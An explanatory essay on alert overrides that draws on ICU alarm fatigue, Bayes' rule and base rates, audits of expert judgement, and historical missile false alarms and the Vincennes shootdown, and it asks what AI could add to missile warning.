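# Can machines learn the judgement that human operators use to override automated alerts?

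## Alerts, overrides and what an operator adds

An automated warning system sends an alert when its measurements suggest a danger is present. Hospitals use such systems to monitor patients' hearts, universities to identify students who may drop out, companies to find intruders in their computer networks, and nuclear-armed states to detect incoming missiles. In most of these settings, a human operator receives the alert and decides what to do. Operators often decide that the alert is wrong. The best-known operator to do so is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 told his superiors that a satellite warning of American missiles was a malfunction.

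Could a machine learn the judgement that operators use when they reject a warning? If a machine seemed to have learned it, how could anyone show that its judgement was good enough to trust? Both questions are hard to answer while "intuition" refers to several different abilities. The easiest way to distinguish these abilities is to follow a warning from the measurement to the decision.

### From measurement to alert

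A detector takes measurements, compares them with a limit and sends a message when they cross it. The limit is the threshold and the message is the alert. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe how this works in intensive care. A bedside monitor computes heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level over and over, and sends an alert when any of them stays too high or too low for a few seconds. The monitor also runs a program that looks for dangerous patterns in the heart's electrical trace. Six or more early beats in a row from the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster, set off the alert for ventricular tachycardia, a rapid rhythm that can kill. (Hospital staff usually say "alarm" for a monitor's signal and keep "alert" for messages from prescribing software, but both fit the definition.)

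Someone has to choose the threshold for an alert. The manufacturer of the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied recommended a warning above 150 heartbeats a minute, but the hospital, at the University of California, San Francisco, had lowered the limit to 130. The lower limit catches some patients in trouble whom the higher one would miss, but it also triggers alerts for patients who are merely anxious or in pain. An alert when there is no danger is a false alarm. A miss is a real danger that the detector did not flag, or that it flagged and the operator dismissed. Lowering the threshold of any one detector reduces misses but increases false alarms.

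Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots, for every possible threshold, the share of real dangers that set off an alert against the share of harmless cases that do. The curve runs from a detector that never sounds, which catches nothing and raises no false alarms, to one that always sounds. Axelsson (1999) illustrates the trouble with a permissive rule in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*: treating every large red nose as a clown's will find all the clowns, but also Rudolph the reindeer. Changing the threshold only moves a detector along its curve. To catch more dangers at the same rate of false alarms, it needs better measurements or a better analysis of the ones it has.

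In practice, many alerts are false. Drew and colleagues stored every alert from 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days and counted more than 2.5 million, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alerts against all the electrical traces, blood-pressure readings and patient records, and judged 88.8% to be false. Even brushing one's teeth could trigger a false alert. True alerts did not always require action either. Of 168 genuine episodes of ventricular tachycardia, 93% ended too soon to need treatment. Reviewers therefore often count "non-actionable" alerts, a wider class than false ones. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that about 72% to 99% of alerts were non-actionable in earlier studies, and up to 94% in more recent syntheses.

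### Why most alerts of a rare danger are false

Faulty sensors and badly chosen limits explain some of these numbers. But even an excellent detector will send mostly false alarms if the danger is rare enough. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs, whether or not there is an alert.

Take a missile-warning system that delivers a verdict every ten minutes. The figures are illustrative and describe no real system:

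- In any ten-minute window the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million, or about one attack in 190 years.
- If an attack is under way, the detector sends an alert 99% of the time.
- If no attack is under way, the detector still sends an alert in 1 window in 100,000. A year has 52,560 such windows, so this comes to about one false alarm every two years.

Most people would call this a very good detector. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert from it is true:

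P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alert | no attack)]

With these numbers, the numerator is 0.0000001 × 0.99, or 0.000000099. The denominator is that figure plus almost exactly 0.00001. Dividing the two gives 0.0098, a chance of roughly 1%.

A billion windows, or about 19,000 years of monitoring, would contain about 100 attacks. The detector would catch 99 of them but would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. False alarms would outnumber true alerts by about 100 to 1 because nearly all the windows contain no attack, and each of those is a chance for a false alarm.

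Axelsson reached the same figure with the example of a medical test. If a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People usually guess far too high because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson admits that the answer was a surprise to him too.

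Axelsson was writing about computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If the detector raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 100,000 and catches every intrusion, about two thirds of its alerts are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts are real, even when the detector catches every intrusion. The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson makes clear that the assumptions are his own estimates, but detectors have fallen far short of the false-alarm rate they require. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors of the time still raised false alarms at a rate of around 1 in 100, and very few reached 1 in 1,000.

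Axelsson expected that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. In hospitals, the same habit can lead to deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a death in 2010 at a prestigious medical centre, where a patient's monitor sent several alerts for a slow heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day could recall hearing them.

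### The operator as a second judge

An operator who neither obeys every alert nor ignores them all judges each one using context, meaning facts that bear on whether the alert is true but are not among the detector's inputs. How much the operator can do with an alert depends partly on how the system words it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the Soviet satellite system displayed the word "launch" when it had measured a flash. Displaying "flash" would have left the operator an extra step of interpretation, and they argue that it would also have lowered the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

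An override is a decision that goes against what an alert or a score recommends. A nurse overrides a heart alert by silencing it and leaving the patient untreated, and a doctor overrides a risk score by admitting a patient when the score recommends discharge. The term doesn't imply that the decision was right or wrong. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, warn against reading overrides as inattention or unsafe care. The alert may duplicate an earlier one, come at the wrong point in the work, or concern an exception that the nurse already knows about. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can also become automatic, so that clinicians dismiss true alerts along with false ones.

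When an override rests on judgement, the operator may contribute unrecorded information, better reasoning from the same information, or a different view of which error is worse. A machine would need something different to match each of these contributions.

Operators can sometimes use information that an automated system doesn't record. *Tremor Artifact Presenting as Pseudo-Ventricular Tachycardia* (Ul Haiy, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a 47-year-old hospital patient whose monitor showed what looked like ventricular tachycardia, at up to 240 beats a minute. The monitor picks up electrical signals through the chest wall, so it had no direct measure of her pulse or movement. The emergency team found that she was alert, with normal blood pressure and a pulse of 93, and that she had a tremor that coincided with the alerts. But her potassium and magnesium were low, which makes true ventricular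 tachycardia more likely. The staff corrected both and called in a cardiologist before concluding that the tremor was the cause.

A machine needs new inputs to match this contribution, and sometimes these are already available. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an earlier algorithm that checked heart-rhythm alerts against the patient's blood pressure, because a heart in real trouble stops pumping blood normally. It suppressed 59.7% of the false alarms. The only true alerts it suppressed were for ventricular tachycardia, where it silenced 9.4% of them. For a drug-allergy alert, the patient's file may already note that the patient has tolerated the drug. Other facts never enter any data that a machine could learn from. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient looks worse than yesterday but never write it down.

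Operators can also reason better from the same information the monitor has. In the tremor case, doctors who reviewed the monitor's own trace found normal heartbeats beneath the large, fast waves of the tremor. These heartbeats could be seen without visiting the bedside. Drew and colleagues found a similar weakness in the San Francisco monitors, which undercounted heartbeats that were faint in some electrical leads but plain in others. They recommended that manufacturers make the software use every available lead.

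Here a machine needs a better model but no new sensor. Comparing leads would not have been enough for Ul Haiy and colleagues' patient, whose trace looked much the same in all of them. But cardiologists have described specific marks that identify a tremor, and a programmer can write those into a rule. Tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully state, is harder to give a machine, which would have to learn it from examples.

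**Weighing the two errors differently.** Two operators can have the same facts, reason equally well and agree on the odds, yet decide differently because they weigh unnecessary responses and misses differently. Let F be how bad an operator considers an unnecessary response and M how bad they consider a miss, and count a correct decision as zero. If the chance of danger is p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F from responding and p × M from standing by, so responding is better when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). A nurse who considers a miss nine times as bad as an unnecessary response should act when the chance of danger is above 10%, and one who considers it 99 times as bad should act above 1%. If a patient's chance of trouble is 5%, the first nurse should stand by and the second should respond, even though neither has misjudged the patient.

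Differences of this sort are easy to confuse with differences in skill. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compared six examiners who judged salivary gland growths from ultrasound images. One examiner was best at telling malignant growths from benign ones. Two others were worse at it and were also readier to call a growth malignant, so their false alarms had two causes. Governments can differ in the same way. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about a warning system that reports a nonexistent attack, while Chinese officials worry most about one that misses a real attack, because they fear that a surprise strike could disarm them.

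A machine can match this contribution if it is given a different objective, which may only require moving a threshold. This is far easier than building a sensor or training a better model. But somebody has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because that can't be learned from any amount of data about hearts or missiles.

### Telling the contributions apart

A log of overrides shows what operators did and seldom why. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test that can pick out unrecorded information from such a log. They start with a simple model. An outcome Y depends on X, which both the algorithm and the expert can see, and on U, which only the expert can see:

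Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm predicts Y from X as precisely as it can. The expert uses both X and U but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, but the expert's prediction still contains information about U that no algorithm using only X could supply.

The test checks for this leftover content. It pairs cases in which X is the same or nearly so, randomly swaps the expert's two decisions within each pair, and measures how well the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes, repeating the shuffle many times. If the expert used only X, the real decisions should fit no better than the shuffled ones. If they fit clearly better, the expert knew something that was not in X. Better reasoning from X or a more cautious threshold would not produce this result, since either would treat the paired cases alike. Alur and colleagues also describe a version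 that pairs cases by the algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs. That version would also detect better reasoning from X, so running both could help to separate better reasoning from extra information.

The test was tried on emergency-department decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the doctors' decisions contained information about who needed a hospital bed that the nine inputs did not. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the score could replace the doctors.

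*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who received algorithmic alerts about students at risk. The advisers held 5,269 meetings and logged what they did in each from a list of 20 kinds of intervention. Five kinds passed the test, and the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of all interventions plausibly drew on context an algorithm would have lacked. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. This is weaker evidence than the emergency-department result, because an adviser's help can change how a student fares. Even help given at random could create a statistical link between advice and grades, and the researchers prove that observational records alone cannot establish that the advisers targeted their help well.

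## Case reports: missile warnings that people rejected

Reports on missile warnings often explain why the people on duty disbelieved an alert, which override logs leave out. Few serious false alarms are public, but investigators, official historians or the officers themselves recorded those reasons in several cases. The best known date from October 1960, November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983. The first three involved NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The 1983 alert reached Petrov in a bunker near Moscow.

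### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The United States built its first Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radar at Thule, in north-west Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a once-secret Air Force study, describes how it worked. Four fixed antennas, each wider than a football field is long, sent out two flat fans of radar pulses, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees. A computer used an object's position, course and speed to estimate its path and where it would land. The planners expected between 15 and 37 minutes of warning. They had asked for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and the atmosphere, but nobody had considered that the moon could cause them too.

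On 5 October 1960, days after the station began initial operations, the moon rose into the radar's lower fan. NORAD's headquarters in Colorado received an alarm at level five, then the highest. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the system gave a 99.9% certainty of a massive Soviet attack. Wright also points out that the radar had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon, in the right place for an attack.

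The mistake was about distance. A radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the moon's echo took 2.6 seconds to return. An echo from the edge of the radar's normal range, about 2,500 nautical miles, takes about 0.03 seconds. But a radar that keeps sending pulses can match a late echo of an old pulse to a newer pulse, which makes a distant object appear close.

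The only reason Ray gives for NORAD's disbelief is that the computer never predicted any points of impact. Time, describing a television re-creation of the night, adds that more than a hundred objects appeared and that the computer showed no point of origin for them. The most famous reason comes from a much weaker source. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is and learns that he is at the United Nations in New York. This story may well be true, but Ray's history does not mention it. The same article says that the system counted nearly 1,000 missiles when American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had only four that could reach the United States. It also says that Slemon noticed that the radars in Alaska and England could not confirm the attack, but by Ray's dates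 those stations did not begin operating until 1961 and 1963.

The staff also knew that the radar was new. Inspectors declared it ready for manual operation only at the end of December, and builders had only just started on a second type of radar, meant partly to reduce false alarms. Ray doesn't list the radar's newness among the reasons, though it would be natural to distrust such a new system.

Accounts of the mood vary widely. In a 1973 version reproduced by Det danske Fredsakademi, crews fuelled missiles and took 20 minutes to work out what had happened. Ray also mentions 20 minutes, but as the time the moon took to climb from the lower radar fan to the upper one. A missile whose whole flight lasted 33 to 46 minutes would have climbed much faster, so the slow rise was a clue. Brainerd Holmes, who had managed the radar project, realised that the signals were coming from the moon when he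 heard them described over the telephone at his home in New Jersey. Wright estimates that a president would have had perhaps 10 minutes to decide whether to launch.

### A simulated attack, 1979

By the late 1970s the American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars to detect the missile itself some minutes later. A Senate inquiry's report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that many other things give off similar heat, and that a satellite sensitive enough to catch every launch will pick up some of them. Whenever one did, duty officers at four command posts held a conference call. They held 1,544 routine calls in 1979 and another 78 about detections that might threaten North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought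 in more senior officers. This happened four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The last stage, a "missile attack conference" that includes the president, had never taken place.

One of the four warnings came on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon detected a falling rocket body and misidentified it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

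On 9 November the screens at NORAD showed a mass attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a local fault seemed unlikely because the same picture appeared at all four command posts and looked like a full-scale strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. At least ten fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

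NORAD was testing software on its warning computers with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow appeared on the live display. Newspapers blamed an operator for loading the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. They had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, NORAD got a separate test centre that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

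Staff simply looked at the satellite and radar data directly and found no launches. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. But they said this six weeks later, when Hart wanted to know why nobody had told the president, so they had a strong reason to remember being confident.

A better-known story suggests less confidence in Washington. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he asked for confirmation before calling him. Odom rang back with a figure of 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates the call to November 1979,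 but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 is consistent with the June 1980 fault, which replaced zeros with twos, but the figure of 250 is not.

### Twos in place of zeros, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Later, a screen at the Pentagon's command centre also showed missiles launched from submarines.

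Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why every command post decided within minutes that the data were false:

- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers on the screens did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warning. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continually sent the other posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages. On 6 June, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning came back. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), from that day, records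 that some bomber crews started their engines again.

In this case, people could reject the alert and still respond to it. Starting an engine does little harm and a crew can switch it off again, so it makes sense even when an attack is very unlikely. Launching a missile would need far stronger evidence. In the earlier formula, each action has its own F, the harm of doing it unnecessarily, and therefore its own threshold. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. New orders then required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with the data arriving directly from the sensors before doing so.

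Officials and auditors disagreed about how serious the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the machines' warnings to be false. The GAO's 1981 report said that the warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and the GAO later testified to Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

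### Five missiles, 1983

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system, Oko, watched the American missile fields for the flare of a launch. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) reports that Oko entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Few people knew its weaknesses better than Petrov, the deputy head of the department that worked on its algorithms. He spent most of his time improving its software and regularly took 12-hour shifts in the control centre to keep up with the system.

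Early on 26 September 1983 a siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. Petrov described the night in an interview for BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov recalled that there was no rule about how long he could think, but that he knew every second of delay took time from the country's leaders. According to Russia Matters, he had 10 minutes.

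Petrov has given several reasons for his doubt. He had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, but the screen showed only five missiles. The radar operators told him they saw nothing, although his instructions were to treat the computer's output as decisive. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed all 28 or 29 levels of checks needed to confirm a target, and he was "not quite sure it was possible" for a target to do so in those circumstances. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that Petrov knew the system was new and relatively untested.

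Stanislav Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When 23 minutes had passed without an explosion, he knew he had been right. Investigators traced the alert to a satellite that had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches.

The lack of radar detections probably meant less to Petrov at the time than most retellings suggest. Ground radar can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that Soviet radar would have picked up real missiles some minutes after the satellites did. In the first minutes, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not an attack was under way, so the empty screens became strong evidence only later.

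### Sorting the reasons

The table sorts these reasons by what the operator contributed. It includes the Khrushchev and Brzezinski stories, with the doubts already mentioned.

| Alert | Information the alert left out | Reasoning from what was on the screen | Weighing the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Khrushchev was in New York; the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles | No launch point and no predicted impacts | |
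| 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no launches | | Brzezinski wanted confirmation before calling the president |
| 1980 | Satellites and radars showed no launches; other command posts saw different numbers | The numbers followed no sensible sequence | Crews started engines, which they could easily reverse |
| 1983 | Radar operators saw nothing; Oko was new and unfinished | Only five missiles; the alert passed every check too easily | Petrov believed that nobody could correct a false report |

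Some entries could go in two columns. Petrov saw on his screen that five missiles had been reported, but his belief that an attack would be massive came from briefings. A program with the same screen data but no information about American strategy could not have reached his conclusion.

Very little of the missing information was secret or hard to put into words. Khrushchev's visit was public, and the direct sensor data in 1979 and 1980 were on other screens in the same buildings. Unlike a nurse's unrecorded impression that a patient looks worse, most of what the missile crews knew was already in some record or could have been put in one, but nobody had connected it to the alert.

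Most of the reasoning could also be written as a one-line rule, such as "distrust an attack with no predicted impacts". The exception may be Petrov's sense that something was wrong, which NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* calls a gut feeling and Physics Today calls a hunch. His suspicion of a perfect alert looks most like tacit knowledge, since it came from long experience of how the software behaved. He could explain it afterwards, but it is much less certain that he could have written it down as a rule the day before.

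### How much five missiles should count

Bayes' rule gives a sense of how strong Petrov's main argument was. Take the imaginary missile detector described earlier, whose alerts had about a 1% chance of being true. Suppose that 1 real attack in 100 would begin with just five missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show about that number. Five missiles are then 50 times likelier in a malfunction than in an attack. The simplest way to include this is to work with odds, the chance of an attack divided by the chance of a false alarm:

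odds after seeing five missiles = odds after the alert × P(five | attack) ÷ P(five | malfunction)

= 1/99 × 1/50 = 1/4,950

The chance of an attack falls from 1% to about 0.02%. If radar would have detected nine out of ten attacks by then, an empty radar screen would divide the odds by another ten. It would not change the odds if the missiles could not yet have risen above the horizon.

Thirty years later, Petrov told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50, far above the calculated 0.02%, and that he had never been absolutely sure. Part of the gap may come from the base rate. The calculation assumes an attack about once in 190 years, but September 1983 was unusually tense. The Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. If an attack was 100 times likelier than usual that night, the alert alone would have made the chance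 about 50%, and accounting for the five missiles would have lowered it to 2%. For the chance to still be 50% after accounting for the missiles, the base rate would have to be 5,000 times the assumed rate, or about one attack every two weeks.

These sums use invented numbers, and a real Oko alert was surely less reliable than one from the imaginary detector, but they show how much an operator's conclusion can depend on a base rate that nobody knows. They also show that the strength of the argument from five missiles depends on how likely it is that a real attack would be massive. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket appeared on Russian radar as a single missile. According to Today I Found Out, some people wondered why the Americans would launch only one, while others suggested that it was meant to disable Russian defences with an electromagnetic pulse before the main attack. Anyone who believed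 the second explanation would not be reassured by a small number of missiles.

If Petrov really thought the odds were even, his reasons for doubt cannot fully explain what he did. By the earlier formula, someone who puts the chance of danger at 50% should respond unless an unnecessary response is at least as bad as a miss. Petrov must then have thought that reporting a false attack would be at least as bad as failing to report a real one. His remark to the BBC that nobody could have corrected his mistake supports this interpretation. However, by "50-50" he may have meant only that he had been very unsure.

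There are good reasons to doubt the BBC article's claim that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Russia Matters reports that the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, so Petrov was not the only barrier between the satellites and the country's leaders. The radars would still have shown nothing a few minutes later, and the leaders would have had to decide whether to believe him or the radars. Russia Matters also notes that how close such incidents came to war is often debated. Petrov's report that the alarm was false did remove one reason to launch at a dangerous time.

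### What a record without attacks leaves open

The operators were right in every one of these cases, but this is not strong evidence for human judgement, because no attack ever came. An officer who dismissed every alert without looking at the screen would have had the same perfect record. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 alone, American duty officers held 147 conference calls about detections that might threaten North America, and that officer would have been right each time that there was no attack. The cases can help explain how people avoid acting on false alarms, but not how often the same people would miss a real attack.

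In 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who had dealt well with false data, could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of it. They described "an air of confusion" at the command posts after the staff had decided that the alert was false. If real missiles had appeared during that confusion, the three good reasons for disbelief might have delayed the right response.

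The sample is also small and not random. A false alarm becomes a case report when someone leaks, investigates or declassifies it. The public knew of the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 within days, but a related one on 28 May stayed secret for decades. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November 1979 alarm that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials were complacent about them. There may be other cases in which an operator had worse reasons, or in which a superior stopped a mistake before it became widely known.

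Hindsight may also have shaped the explanations, which all date from after the operators knew that they had been right. People tend to remember the clues that pointed to the truth and forget the ones that pointed elsewhere, and the accounts do not always agree even on simple facts. Messmer says that the army reprimanded Petrov for failing to follow protocol, but Petrov told the BBC that it was for mistakes in the logbook. Early press reports of the 1979 alarm, one of which is in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), said that officials had thought it too unimportant to tell anyone senior. But if Gates was right about the date, Brzezinski had been told and was waiting to call the president.

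Luck and timing also matter. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same false alarms could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Petrov, the only officer on his team with a civilian education, thought that his colleagues, trained to give and obey orders, would have reported an attack. Nobody can test that, but if he was right, the system could not count on the officer on duty having the judgement to reject a false warning.

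### What AI could add to missile warning

The United States is now considering where AI could help with these decisions. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several projects and proposals, and the old false alarms give a rough idea of what each might achieve.

One approach is to filter out false tracks. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify whether it is a missile. Another proposal is to compare the heat from a suspected launch with the heat recorded from earlier missiles. A filter of this kind might well have rejected the moon, which rose too slowly to resemble a missile. It might also have rejected the sunlight in 1983, but this is less certain because the Oko alert had already passed 28 or 29 checks designed to catch such errors. In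 1979 it could have made matters worse, because the simulated missiles were supposed to look real and the filter might have classified them as real. In June 1980 there was no track for it to examine.

Combining sensors would have been more useful. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources and find connections that an analyst might miss. A program with access to every sensor could have shown at once that no satellite or radar had detected the supposed attacks of 1979 and 1980. This was the main check that people made. It needs no intuition and hardly needs AI, because a simple rule could hold back any attack message that lacks a matching detection. The first few minutes of a case like Petrov's would be harder, because the satellites report missiles that the radars could not yet detect. The program would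 need a way to determine when the lack of a radar detection is evidence against an attack.

AI could also look for unusual patterns in sensor readings to identify faulty equipment. Agahi considers this especially promising because technical failures have caused several false alarms. But a program that monitored only the sensors would have found nothing wrong in the false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980. In 1960 the radar wasn't broken. In 1979 the computers were displaying a test. In 1980 the sensors were working, but there was a faulty chip in the equipment that wrote NORAD's outgoing messages. A program that compared the messages sent to different command posts would have caught that fault.

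None of these tools would supply the political part of the operators' reasoning. Agahi warns that AI may detect a launch well and still lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat. Someone could give a program Khrushchev's travel schedule, an estimate of the Soviet arsenal and a description of how the United States would probably attack. It is harder to know in advance which facts will matter. In October 1960 and September 1983, people had to deal with alerts that no rule yet covered. It was easy to add a rule about the moon after the first, and Soviet engineers rewrote their software to deal with sunlight after the second.

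A program could try to learn this wider judgement from examples, but Messmer points out that there is very little data from nuclear crises, and that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could misread the signals. The records contain thousands of false detections and no attacks, so a model trained only on them could reach perfect accuracy by calling every alert false. To teach it what an attack looks like, engineers would have to simulate one, and the simulation would include their assumptions about how the enemy would behave, such as how many missiles it would launch first.

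## Case reports: judgements that failed

The missile crews who rejected false warnings became famous because they were right. Investigations also describe people who disbelieved correct data, or who accepted a false message that somebody could have checked. A machine-learning program that imitates operators will copy their mistakes along with their successes.

### A climbing airliner, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The ship's Aegis defence system tracked the plane's altitude, speed and course. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that Navy investigators found the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was moving at a fighter's speed and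 descending to attack. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the plane nine miles from the ship and killed all 290 people on board.

The first mistake concerned the plane's identity. Aircraft transponders send out identifying codes, and military planes have their own. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator picked up a military code from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and attached it to the airliner taking off. Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian code, but this did not reassure the officer coordinating air defence, who knew that Iranian military aircraft sent both. A sailor checked the published flight schedule and found no matching flight; the control room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. During the gun battle, Rogers then received a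 report that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

The belief that the plane was descending may have come from a mix-up of the track numbers that Aegis gives to each object. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a much weaker source than the Navy, says that Rogers asked about the plane using the number 4474. By then the computer had switched the airliner to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using for it. The computer had reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers heard that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. If this account is right, the common summary that the machine was right and the people were wrong leaves out part of the machine's role. Its measurements were correct, but its numbering made it easy to ask about the wrong plane.

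Still, the Vincennes's own radar showed the airliner climbing. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of the Sides judged the same aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired. The available data were therefore good enough for a correct decision.

Investigators put much of the blame on stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the sailors had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never been in a battle. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rogers was looking for proof that the plane was harmless, which suggests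 a low threshold for firing. A captain who fears losing his ship may reasonably set a low threshold, but errors in the data are then more likely to lead him to fire on a harmless plane.

Expecting an attack during a battle was also reasonable. The worst error was letting that expectation affect how the crew read the altitude. Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose the crew had thought an attack and an innocent flight equally likely before they considered the altitude. Suppose also that 10% of attackers would be climbing at that point and 90% descending, while 99% of airliners would be climbing and 1% descending. Then:

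odds of attack if the plane is climbing = 0.10 ÷ 0.99 = 0.10, a chance of about 9%

odds of attack if the plane is descending = 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, a chance of about 99%

If the probability that the plane is hostile is 9%, then by the earlier formula, firing is justified only if failing to fire on an attacker is about ten times as bad as shooting down an innocent plane. At 99%, almost any captain would fire. Petrov used what he knew about American strategy to judge how likely an attack was, whereas the Vincennes crew's expectations changed what they thought their instruments showed.

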